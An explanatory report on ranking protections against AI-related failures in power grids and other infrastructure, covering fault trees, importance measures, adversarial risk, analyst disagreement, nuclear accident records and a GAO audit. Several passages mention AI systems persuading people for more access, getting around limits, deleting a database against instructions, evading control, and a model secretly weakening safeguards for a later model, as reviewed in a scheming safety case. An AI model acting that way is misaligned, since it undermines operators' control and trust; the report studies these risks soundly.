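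Even poor estimates can be useful for showing where people disagree. Suppose two of the grid company's engineers agree that the risk from an intruder is "low". When they write down a probability for each step, one gets an overall risk of one in 2,000 a year and the other gets one in 200. They find that they disagree only about whether the safety limits would still work after an intruder had taken over the control network. Neither figure may be accurate, but the engineers now know that they need to check the wiring diagram for the safety limits.

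## How does a list of pathways become a ranking of protections?

The grid company's outage tree gives a total of about 0.00054 long outages a year, but the company can't tell from that total what to fix. Suppose it can afford only one or two improvements this year. The tree has six events that it could try to make less likely. Engineers compare such events using *importance measures*, which measure how much each event contributes to the probability of the unwanted outcome.

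### Importance measures

The Fussell-Vesely measure is one of the most widely used importance measures. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) defines it as the probability of the minimal cut sets that contain an event, divided by the probability of all the cut sets together. Slow restoration is in both of the tree's cut sets, so its importance is 1. The two events on the intruder's route each have an importance of 0.0005 ÷ 0.00054, or about 0.93. The three on the advice route each have an importance of 0.00004 ÷ 0.00054, or about 0.07. The six figures add up to more than 1 because every outage requires several events together.

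| Event | Fussell-Vesely importance | Yearly total if the event becomes half as likely | Yearly total if the event is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration is slow | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.0054 |
| An intruder reaches the control network | 0.93 | 0.00029 | 0.0100 |
| Independent safety limits fail | 0.93 | 0.00029 | 0.0050 |
| The assistant gives unsafe advice | 0.07 | 0.00052 | 0.0007 |
| The operator accepts it | 0.07 | 0.00052 | 0.0009 |
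| Automatic protection fails | 0.07 | 0.00052 | 0.0025 |

Faster restoration is the best single improvement, and keeping intruders out is almost as good. Training operators to reject bad advice would barely change the total.

The last column matters for maintenance. Dividing it by the present total gives the *risk achievement worth*, which is about 4.6 for automatic protection. Improving that protection would achieve little, but if the company neglected it until it always failed, long outages would become 4.6 times as likely. A company that looked only at the Fussell-Vesely column might therefore cut maintenance that it needs. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) distinguished a measure for choosing improvements from one for identifying what has to stay reliable.

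Nuclear regulators use both measures to help decide which reactor components need special treatment. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, an expert panel makes the final decision, and nobody calculates how much the resulting requirements change the risk.

The name Fussell-Vesely also has a second definition. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the power industry's research institute, defines it as the fraction by which the total would fall if the event never happened. Bäckström and colleagues call this the fractional contribution and recommend it for setting priorities. The two definitions give almost the same answers for the outage tree, but they diverge when failures are common and cut sets overlap. Suppose a control room loses its view of the grid when any two of its three data links fail, and each link has a 50 percent chance of failing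 in a severe storm. The cut-set formula gives each link an importance of 0.75. Making one link perfect would cut the chance of losing the view from 50 to 25 percent, a fractional contribution of 0.5. The cut-set figure is higher because it includes storms in which all three links fail, when repairing one would not restore the view.

### One flaw behind several barriers

The table assumes that the events are independent. Suppose instead that 10 percent of the assistant's unsafe advice comes from an error in a digital model of the grid, and that the operator's screen and the automatic protection use the same model. When this error causes the bad advice, the operator sees nothing wrong and the protection doesn't act. The probability of a long outage through the advice route becomes:

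0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.002036

That is about fifty times the earlier figure of 0.00004. The total rises to about 0.0025, and the advice route now makes up 80 percent of it. Halving the chance of unsafe advice barely changed the total before, but would now cut it to 0.0015. Halving intruder access would cut it only to 0.0023. Faster restoration still lowers the total most, to 0.0013.

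The value of the human check now depends on how the company would improve it. Better training might stop operators from accepting ordinary bad advice, but they would still be relying on a misleading screen when the model is at fault. If training is the only improvement, operator acceptance has an importance of about 0.01. If the company gave operators an independent source of readings, so that they could catch the shared error too, the importance would be 0.80. Bäckström and colleagues describe the same choice in risk software, which can count only a component's independent failures or also include those it shares with others. Their own company's program currently counts only the independent ones, so an analyst who relied on it here could conclude that the human check hardly matters.

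Most of the probabilities are guesses, but restoration stays at the top whatever their values because both routes pass through it. Halving the probability of slow restoration halves the total, and halving the probability of any other single event can't reduce the total by more.

This ranking holds only if restoration is independent of the faulty digital model. If crews need the model to restart the grid, the shared flaw makes slow restoration certain, and the total rises to about 0.02. Halving the ordinary chance of slow restoration would then reduce the total by only about 1 percent. Before paying for more repair crews, the company should check that they can restart the grid without the model, perhaps from printed plans. An analyst can test other rankings by changing the doubtful assumptions one at a time and seeing which protections stay near the top.

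### Starting from the consequence

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a method called *consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering*. A team using it assumes that a skilled attacker will eventually get in, so it doesn't have to guess how likely an attack is. The team picks the few events that the organisation could not tolerate, traces which equipment, people and suppliers each event depends on, and works out where an attacker would have to act. It then looks for engineering changes that would prevent each event or limit the damage, preferably ones that no computer can override.

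In the outage tree, this means treating the intruder's access as certain. The total becomes about one long outage a century, nearly all of it through the intruder's route. The company can reduce that total by strengthening the safety limits or speeding up restoration, but not by keeping intruders out, because their access is already assumed. The company may end up spending heavily on defending against an attack that nobody would attempt, so the approach makes most sense for outcomes severe enough to justify protection at almost any plausible probability. It can also cover accidents if the team assumes that the AI will at some point give the worst command its permissions allow.

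The Atlantic Council's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Prioritization* (2023) proposes a way to rank attack scenarios and critical organisations across sectors. It borrows a rule for nuclear weapons, which must always work when intended and never go off by accident or sabotage. A reservoir valve similarly must open when the town needs water and stay shut when opening it would cause a flood. Backup equipment helps ensure that the valve opens when needed, but adding another controller that can open it might make it harder to ensure that it stays shut when it should.

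A government can't analyse every piece of equipment, so it has to narrow the list first. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, suggests doing this in stages. Officials identify the sectors that depend on AI, then the functions that AI makes possible within them, and then the functions whose disruption could seriously damage the economy, public health or national security. Finally, they identify the hardware and software that need protection. At the grid company, the early stages would exclude AI that writes billing letters but keep the dispatcher.

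This approach follows a 2013 executive order under which the government listed organisations where a cyberattack could have catastrophic effects. MITRE considers such a list a quick way to find out whom to talk to, but not enough to show where protection belongs. The weakness might be in the AI model, the vendor's development process, the product that contains the model or a service that connects to it. For example, requirements that apply only to a grid company would do little about an error that its vendor sends to every customer.

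MITRE also recommends agreeing on what level of harm is unacceptable before deciding whether to use AI for a function at all. It admits that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and suggests using existing government thresholds for consistency. The scenarios can be rough, because officials only need to estimate the harm to the right order of magnitude. But a rough scenario can omit a barrier that would have kept the harm below the threshold.

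The recommendation on *foundation models*, general-purpose AI models on which many products rely, best fits the shared-flaw calculation. MITRE says these models are only part of the risk but have an unusual potential to spread disruption, because a vulnerability in one could affect dozens of industries. Company-by-company rankings would miss this. Each company might reasonably place the model tenth on its list, while a regulator looking across all the companies would put it first. MITRE wrote about cyberattacks, but an unintentional error in a widely used model could cause the same kind of disruption.

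### Limiting what the AI can do

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, take a different starting point because researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system cause a loss of control, or how advanced those abilities would have to be. They suggest concentrating on three things that people can decide without settling that question:

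- the *deployment context*, meaning what the AI is for and where it works;
- its *affordances*, the means it has of affecting the world, such as internet access or a connection to a power station;
- its *permissions*, the actions it has authority to take with those means.

The danger depends on what the AI does as well as where it is used. Stix and colleagues contrast a military AI that transcribes archived documents with one that helps select targets. Similarly, the grid company could have an AI summarise its old meeting minutes without much concern, but the dispatcher needs close attention. The company should also consider whether a mistake by either system could spread to others.

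The company would then go through the affordances one by one. The dispatcher needs a connection to the power stations, but probably doesn't need email or permission to create cloud accounts. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action each remaining connection allows and restricting permissions to the minimum the task requires. The company might let the dispatcher read the repair schedule but not edit it, and change a station's output by no more than 50 megawatts at a time. Removing a connection closes a pathway completely, so the company doesn't need to estimate how often the AI would have misused that connection.

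The framework covers severe cases, from great harm that is hard to contain to human extinction. Stix and colleagues classify smaller incidents, such as an AI deleting a database against instructions, as "deviation" and set them aside. A utility has good reason to include these incidents, because the same restrictions would prevent many of them. Narrower permissions would also have helped in Amazon's Kiro incident.

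Stix and colleagues expect the framework to weaken over time. Restrictions make an AI less useful, so companies will feel pressure to relax them as the technology improves. A very capable AI might also persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the limits. Restrictions can weaken even without scheming by the AI. If the dispatcher needs to exceed its 50-megawatt limit on a stormy night, for example, an operator may sensibly raise the limit and then forget to lower it. Stix and colleagues recommend reviewing the restrictions at set intervals and whenever the risk changes. They also think people should rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

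### Looking for the attacker's bottleneck

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed that analysts studying attacks that use AI look for *bottlenecks*, the stages that take the most time, money or skill. They chose seven typical attack sequences based on records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, then considered where AI could most reduce the time, money or skill required.

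Suppose an attack has four stages that take an expert 2, 3, 40 and 5 days. AI that halves the work in the first stage saves one day out of 50, while AI that halves the work in the third saves 20. Testers should therefore concentrate on whether AI can do the third stage, and defenders should try to keep that stage difficult. A model's average score across all four stages could hide how well it does on the third.

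The bottleneck also moves when AI speeds up a stage. If AI cuts the third stage to two days, the last stage becomes the longest, and defenders who rely on a ranking based on the old figures will focus on the wrong stage. For industrial systems, knowledge of the plant has long been one of the main bottlenecks, so a utility would want to know whether new models are removing it. The analysis doesn't help with the Friday update at the water company, because nobody was attacking.

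### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), rank whole layers of defence instead of individual events. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction from a given danger is:

p = c × g × e

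Here *c* is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose these are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01, so that *p* is 0.001. Halving any one of them halves *p*, but subtracting the same amount from each has different effects. Taking 0.1 off *c* halves the risk, while taking 0.1 off *g* reduces it by only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking how many times the available money could halve each number. In the outage tree, halving the probability of any event on a route halves the risk from that route. Restoration is the only event on both routes, so halving the probability that it fails reduces the risk from both.

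Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' case for spreading the budget across all three layers depends on diminishing returns, and they say that spreading it is best only when the budget is fairly large. Suppose that halving a layer's chance of failure costs $10 million the first time, $20 million the second and $40 million the third. With $70 million, a government could halve one layer's chance of failure three times, which would cut the overall risk to 1/8 of its original level. If it instead halved all three layers once and two of them again, the same money would cut the risk to 1/32. With only $10 million, it would have to choose one layer.

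Some layers of protection aren't worth much money. The effects of a large asteroid hitting the Earth would almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies instead of trying to contain the damage. A faulty AI update that reaches every utility within minutes might also leave little time to respond. A blackout that spreads from region to region gives people more chances to intervene, provided their plans for doing so still work. For example, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on computers.

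The formula omits interactions between layers, an acknowledged limitation, and it doesn't show how to divide money between different dangers. *No Place to Hide?* studies how well different places could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including large-scale cyberattacks. It finds that isolation, self-sufficiency, good governance and decentralisation improve resilience most often but can conflict with one another. An isolated island, for example, is safer from a spreading blackout but has no neighbour to help it restart its grid the way France helped Spain.

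### What a protection is worth

None of these rankings is complete without costs. Suppose halving the chance of slow restoration would cost the grid company $40 million, mainly for spare equipment, while halving intruder access would cost $5 million. Suppose also that a long outage costs the region $2 billion and that both improvements last 20 years.

| Improvement | Cost | Losses avoided over 20 years, if events are independent | Losses avoided over 20 years, with the shared flaw |
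|---|---|---|---|
| Faster restoration | $40 million | $10.8 million | $50.7 million |
| Less intruder access | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Keeping intruders out is worth the money whether or not the shared flaw exists. Faster restoration prevents more outages, but it is worth the money only if the flaw exists. Investigating the digital model might therefore be the most useful purchase, and it could cost far less than either improvement.

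The table also undervalues restoration because spare equipment would shorten outages from storms and ordinary faults, which the tree leaves out. Avin and colleagues suggest looking more closely at measures like this because they help in many scenarios. Timing also affects costs, so Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards in place before AI becomes too expensive to change.

The benefits of two improvements can't just be added together. If events are independent, halving slow restoration alone removes 0.00027 from the yearly total, and halving intruder access alone removes 0.00025. Doing both removes about 0.0004, not 0.00052, because either one alone would prevent some of the same outages. The company should therefore compare packages of improvements rather than buy items from the top of a list until the money runs out.

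A combination of measures can also outperform any single one. Garcia and von Winterfeldt (2016), in *Defender–Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism*, found this for anti-missile devices on aircraft and control of the ground around airports when the possible consequences were large. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, compare benefits and costs in the last of five phases, after assessing scenarios, consequences, vulnerabilities and threats.

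### Attackers who respond to the ranking

US agencies have often set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argues that the three terms are ambiguous and subjective, that the formula ignores connections between them, and that it can't show how to divide a budget.

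A link between the chance of attack and vulnerability can by itself reverse a ranking. Suppose two substations each have a 10 percent chance of being attacked in a year, and a successful attack on either would cost $100 million. The northern one has a vulnerability of 0.6 all year. The southern one has a vulnerability of 0.9 for half the year, during building work, and 0.1 for the other half, for an average of 0.5. Multiplying the chance of attack, average vulnerability and cost gives expected losses of $6 million in the north and $5 million in the south, so the north ranks first. But if attackers watch the southern site and strike only during the building work, its expected loss is $9 million and it ranks first instead.

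*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes how attackers can learn from a defender's risk ranking. If they read a ranking of five possible attacks, they might avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. They would then choose the third, and the ranking would be wrong because they had used it to make their choice.

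Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has 60 percent, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Plan B looks like the obvious one to defend against. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives:

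0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Splitting the defence saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the attacker can't learn anything that would change their plan, concentrating on B is right after all. Brown and Cox therefore recommend *robust optimisation*, in which the defender considers a range of attack probabilities and chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Cox also recommends models in which the defender predicts how the attacker would best respond to each defence before choosing one.

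Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, defended the older approach by replying that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

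Brown and Cox are right about the logic, but their examples show only that the formula can mislead, not how often it does. Ezell's objection about scale also has some merit, since modeling an attacker's choices requires assumptions about the attacker's goals and information that may be just as uncertain as an attack probability. The two approaches can be combined. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that event trees alone are insufficient for terrorism, which leaves room for using them alongside other methods. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, accept that probabilistic methods have worked for natural and engineering hazards but object to treating intelligent enemies the same way.

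This suggests a rough division of AI failures in infrastructure, based on whether their cause reacts to the company's defences. Ordinary probabilities suit a forecasting model's mistake in a heatwave, because the model isn't reacting to those defences. They may be less suitable for a human attacker or an AI system that is trying to evade control, since either may react.

The grid company can allow for this by asking what blocked intruders would do next. Halving their access was expected to cut the total from 0.00054 to 0.00029. Suppose the blocked intruders corrupt the assistant's documents instead, and this gets past the operator and the automatic protection 8 percent of the time. That adds 0.025 × 0.08 × 0.1, or 0.0002, so the total falls only to 0.00049, a fifth of the expected reduction. Faster restoration would keep its full value because it shortens the outage however the attackers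 got in.

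## Do analysts find the same pathways, and how many do they miss?

The grid company's ranking compares only the pathways on its list. If the most likely pathway to a long outage is missing from the list, the company may spend its money on a smaller problem. The experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk models had no agreed way to check this kind of analysis, so most tests of it come from other fields.

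### A tree with missing branches

In 1978, three psychologists published an experiment on whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. The tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One group of students saw the whole tree, while two other groups saw versions with three named branches removed (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

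Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The students moved only a small part of it, and professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did little better.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share needed to match people who saw the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
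| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

The last column comes from other participants' estimates, not repair records, so the experiment shows that people were inconsistent but not how accurate their estimates were. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

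In *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012 reprint), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that a problem seemed more important when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A grid company that draws four branches for AI failures and one for storms could therefore make AI's share of the risk look larger than it is.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three possible reasons why readers overlook gaps in a fault tree. Roughly, readers may not think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Clearer labels would help with ambiguity but not with availability. For availability, readers would do better to write down their own causes before looking at the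 tree.

Participants in these experiments judged a tree that somebody else had drawn, so the results apply more directly to a manager or regulator reviewing a map than to the engineers who spent months making it. But the mechanics had presumably seen many cars that wouldn't start, while hardly anyone has seen an AI dispatcher cause a blackout, so both reviewers and engineers have less experience to draw on than the mechanics did.

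### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant, using the same documents and a single site visit. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

The seven teams did fairly well at finding hazards. They used different methods and their scenarios differed a lot in detail, but they all identified the most important events. The comparison couldn't reveal a danger that every team missed, because there was no other list of hazards to check against.

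The teams agreed much less about frequencies. Six teams estimated frequencies for a set of 11 common scenarios, and their estimates for the rupture of one pipe ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Part of the difference came from misunderstanding, as the teams had assumed different lengths of pipe and only some had counted it as in use all year. They also used different databases of failures, or chose different figures from the same database.

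The project then gave all the teams the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and they calculated again. This time, the highest estimate for that pipe was only about six times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues say the remaining differences were mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with one exception. But in their table, the highest estimate was still more than 100 times the lowest in four of the 11 scenarios.

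The largest gap, a factor of 14,000, was for an event involving the arm that connects a truck to the plant. One team split this event into four causes, including a truck moving by accident and a badly fitted connection. It found failure data for only one of them, and its guesses about the other three produced by far the highest estimate.

A team's stated uncertainty may not reveal such disagreements. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' results. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

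The teams in the ammonia study agreed more on the rankings than on the numbers. In the recalculated figures, all six ranked a failure of the ship unloading arm first, although their estimates of its frequency ranged from once in 125 years to once in about 77,000 years. The agreement on ranking is encouraging for a company that only needs to know what to fix first.

The seventh team ranked the events very differently because it judged likelihood by counting how many independent failures an accident would need. It placed the ship arm among the least likely events and the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely, while the other six teams had originally put the tank rupture last. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that this approach counts barriers without accounting for their strength. Ranking minimal cut sets by size has the same weakness.

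The teams also interpreted the "catastrophic rupture" of the main refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that all the ammonia would escape at once, others that the concrete outer wall would hold it, and one that 40 percent of the roof would break. For a smaller, pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance within which the gas could kill at least 1 percent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A town planner's safety zone would have been very different depending on which team did the work.

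The teams would probably disagree more about an AI dispatcher, since engineers have decades of data on pipes and a reasonable understanding of how ammonia spreads, but lack comparable knowledge of how an AI dispatcher fails. A similar test would first have to fix the AI's version and permissions, as ASSURANCE fixed the pipe lengths. It would also have to be much faster than ASSURANCE, which took three years, because a utility's supplier might replace the AI several times in that period.

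### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two separate lists can give a rough estimate of how many pathways both missed. Biologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways to a blackout and another finds 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15, or 80 percent, so its own 20 may be about 80 percent of a total of 25. Together the teams found 23, so both may have missed about two. The same reasoning suggests that FMEA and STPA together missed about five hazards in the braking system.

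The estimate is valid only if the teams find pathways independently. Two teams that have read the same reports will tend to find the same pathways and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low. Two teams that use language models to suggest scenarios could have this problem even if they never speak to each other.

A more direct test is to check whether earlier analyses included the accidents that later happened. The nuclear industry provides useful cases, though not an overall miss rate. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems of one reactor because their control cables ran too close together. According to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, the Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of what that fire meant for risk. Detailed fire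 models were developed later.

Analysts found another gap without an accident to reveal it. Early studies concentrated on reactors at full power. In 1990, a French study showed that under some conditions core damage could be about as likely during shutdown or at low power as at full power. The NRC then commissioned analyses of two American plants.

Slovic and colleagues list other things experts tend to overlook, including how people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the flood plain, which can raise average yearly losses. A utility could make the same mistake if it installed a better alarm and then gave its AI more authority because everyone felt safer.

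Whether an accident counts as foreseen depends on how precisely someone describes it. Loss of power at a nuclear plant was a familiar danger long before a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at Fukushima, yet critics complained afterwards that risk models had not predicted the accident. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a year, 12 of the 13 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. An analyst who assumed independence could therefore have listed the right event and still ignored it as too unlikely.

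Counting accidents can also make a good analysis look bad. Suppose there are 100 equally likely pathways to a blackout, and the analysis finds 90. The company blocks 80 of those, leaving ten that the analysis found and ten that it missed. Half of later blackouts will then follow pathways the analysis missed, even though its list was 90 percent complete and blackouts have become 80 percent less common.

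### Predicted and recorded core damage

Missing pathways make the predicted number of accidents too low, so comparing predictions with the actual number is a broader check. Raju counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012. By then, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, or about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years. Raju compared this rate with predictions for three new designs that manufacturers were supplying or hoping to supply to India. The last row of the table adds the average of recent estimates for American plants, from Siu and colleagues.

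| Prediction | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year | Number expected in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| VVER (Rosatom) | 0.0000001 | 0.0015 |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 0.0000005 | 0.008 |
| EPR (Areva) | 0.0000007 | 0.011 |
| Average for operating US plants | 0.00005 | 0.76 |

Raju's test first treats all accident rates as equally plausible, then uses the record to calculate how plausible each one still is. Even if Fukushima's three damaged reactors count as one accident, the chance that the true rate is as low as the VVER figure is about 4 in 10<sup>24</sup>. Raju reports that the conclusion holds even assuming that safety has improved greatly over time or differs greatly between regions.

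However, the manufacturers' figures are for new designs, and the accidents happened in older reactors. The test is strong evidence that the world's existing reactors were far less safe than the manufacturers claim the new designs are. It is weaker evidence about the new designs, because applying it to them requires assuming how much safer they are than the old ones.

The estimates for plants already in operation allow a fairer comparison. If every reactor in the world had matched the American average, the chance of six or more accidents would have been about one in 7,000. Siu and colleagues reject this kind of pooling because it treats all reactors as identical and ignores changes made after earlier accidents. Even within the United States, estimates vary between plants by more than a factor of ten.

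The American record alone is consistent with the American models but too short to confirm them. It contains one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At the models' average accident rate, the chance of at least one in that period is 17 percent. The statistical range Siu and colleagues calculate from the record runs from one accident in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 1,250.

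Raju is persuasive about the lowest figures, but the NRC is right that a regulator can't use a world average to work out which plant needs a better pump. The NRC also accepts that analysts should re-examine their methods when the models differ greatly from the record, which is a significant concession because it relies on such models in its own decisions.

If the models' totals are too low, the cause is more likely to be missing pathways than wrong failure rates for individual parts. Siu and colleagues report that predictions for whole safety systems agreed reasonably well with operating records for four of the five system types compared, and that there was too little data to judge the fifth. Raju likewise argues that once designers have dealt with the obvious routes to an accident, most of the remaining risk comes from unlikely combinations of events.

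AI in infrastructure has no comparable record, and building one would be difficult. If 1,000 utilities ran the same AI model for a year, they would gain 1,000 years of combined operating experience, but one hidden flaw could affect all of them on the same day. A year without failures would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety than the same record from 1,000 independent systems.

### An outside review of an AI safety case

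Some AI developers now write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

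*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months. They recommend that reviewers analyze pathways themselves, compare their analysis with the developer's and assess what the differences mean.

The reviewers found two classes of pathway. In the first, a model weakens the company's safeguards, and a later model exploits the weakened safeguards. The first model might weaken them deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. In the second, a model causes severe harm directly, for example by disrupting critical infrastructure or the financial system. Some of these pathways don't require stealth, because ordinary unreliability could be enough.

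The reviewers cite as evidence the CrowdStrike outage and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither case involved AI or deception, so a safety case limited to deception could reasonably leave them out. But DeepMind's argument also assumes that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and both examples weaken that assumption.

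Many of the reviewers' other concerns are about what the safety case covers. It doesn't define severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether it covered harm from mistakes, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google. Reviewers can't establish that a pathway is missing until the developer has said which pathways the analysis should include.

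The review doesn't show what share of pathways DeepMind missed. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and no access to any detailed hazard analysis behind the published argument, so they could not compare two full lists of pathways. They were also a single team, and ASSURANCE suggests that another team might have described the dangers quite differently.

The whole review took about four person-months, so it is practical to repeat for a major new version of a model. The reviewers think a safety case should state what would make it invalid, partly because it relies on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve. A grid company could take the same approach by asking a second team to map its dispatcher's pathways before that team sees the first map.

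### Using an incomplete list

An incomplete list of pathways can still improve a design. Siu and colleagues explain that regulators often use the same model to compare a plant's estimated risk before and after a proposed change. Many of the model's errors affect both estimates equally, so the difference between them is more reliable than either total.

If the grid company's tree misses routes that cause another 0.002 long outages a year, the true total is 0.00254, not 0.00054. Halving intruder access still prevents 0.00025 outages a year, as the company calculated, so the improvement is still worth its price. The company's only error would be to think it had removed almost half of its risk, when it had removed about a tenth.

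This defence fails if the change affects one of the missing routes. Suppose the company keeps intruders out by blocking remote access to its substations, but repair crews use the same access to restore power after storms. Storms are not in the tree, so the calculation shows only the benefit. Before approving the change, the company should ask its repair crews what it would stop them from doing.

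## Have such assessments guided protection in practice?

The grid company could act on its map as soon as its managers agreed on what to buy, but a national government first has to collect assessments from many agencies. The best-documented attempt to do this for AI is in the United States. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the nine federal agencies that lead on critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and every year after that. In January 2024 they submitted 17 assessments, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector.

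GAO, the congressional auditor, checked each of the 17 assessments against six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment. It counted an activity as fully done only if the assessment covered every part of it.

| Activity | Fully done, out of 17 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | One of the other two did not name its sources |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | Nothing |
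| Identify potential risks, with their threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | Likelihood, in all but one |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure that combines likelihood with impact |
| Identify protections | 16 | One assessment did not do this |
| Match protections to risks | 0 | Seven did this in part and ten not at all |

Officials who read all 17 assessments would have learned where each sector uses AI and what protections exist, but not which danger to deal with first. One assessment estimated likelihood, but it must have left out something else, since none completed the third activity. GAO does not say which sectors did better because the assessments may contain sensitive information, so a water company can't look up how its own sector did.

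### Protections that no risk led to

The protections were sensible. They included testing AI systems, adding backups and fail-safes, having a way to switch off a compromised AI system, and tracking where AI systems' data come from. But one assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable without naming them. Another listed protections against attackers who use AI but didn't connect these protections to the particular attacks it had described.

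GAO thinks the agencies matched protections to risks poorly partly because they had not measured the level of risk. That can't be the whole explanation, because matching doesn't require probabilities. Suppose an assessment lists four risks (intruders, corrupted data, a faulty update and an operator who trusts bad advice) and six protections. If five of the protections are aimed at intruders and the sixth at corrupted data, the list is enough to show that the other two risks have no protection. The agency needs probabilities at the next step, when it can afford only two more protections and has to choose which ones to add.

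Likelihood was harder to estimate. In the GAO interview *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024), Dave Hinchman, who led the audit, says agencies consistently mentioned two problems. They had only 90 days, and they struggled to identify specific uses of a technology that changes so quickly and has few historical records. Even a year would not have solved the second problem. Agencies might still have been able to give a rough range, such as "between once in ten years and once in a hundred", which would have been enough for a first ranking.

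The agencies had also mostly answered the questions DHS asked. In its 2023 guidance and template, DHS did not ask them to assess likelihood or the level of risk, or to match protections to risks. In a new template in August 2024, it asked agencies to match protections to particular uses of AI and to include percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to fill the remaining gaps.

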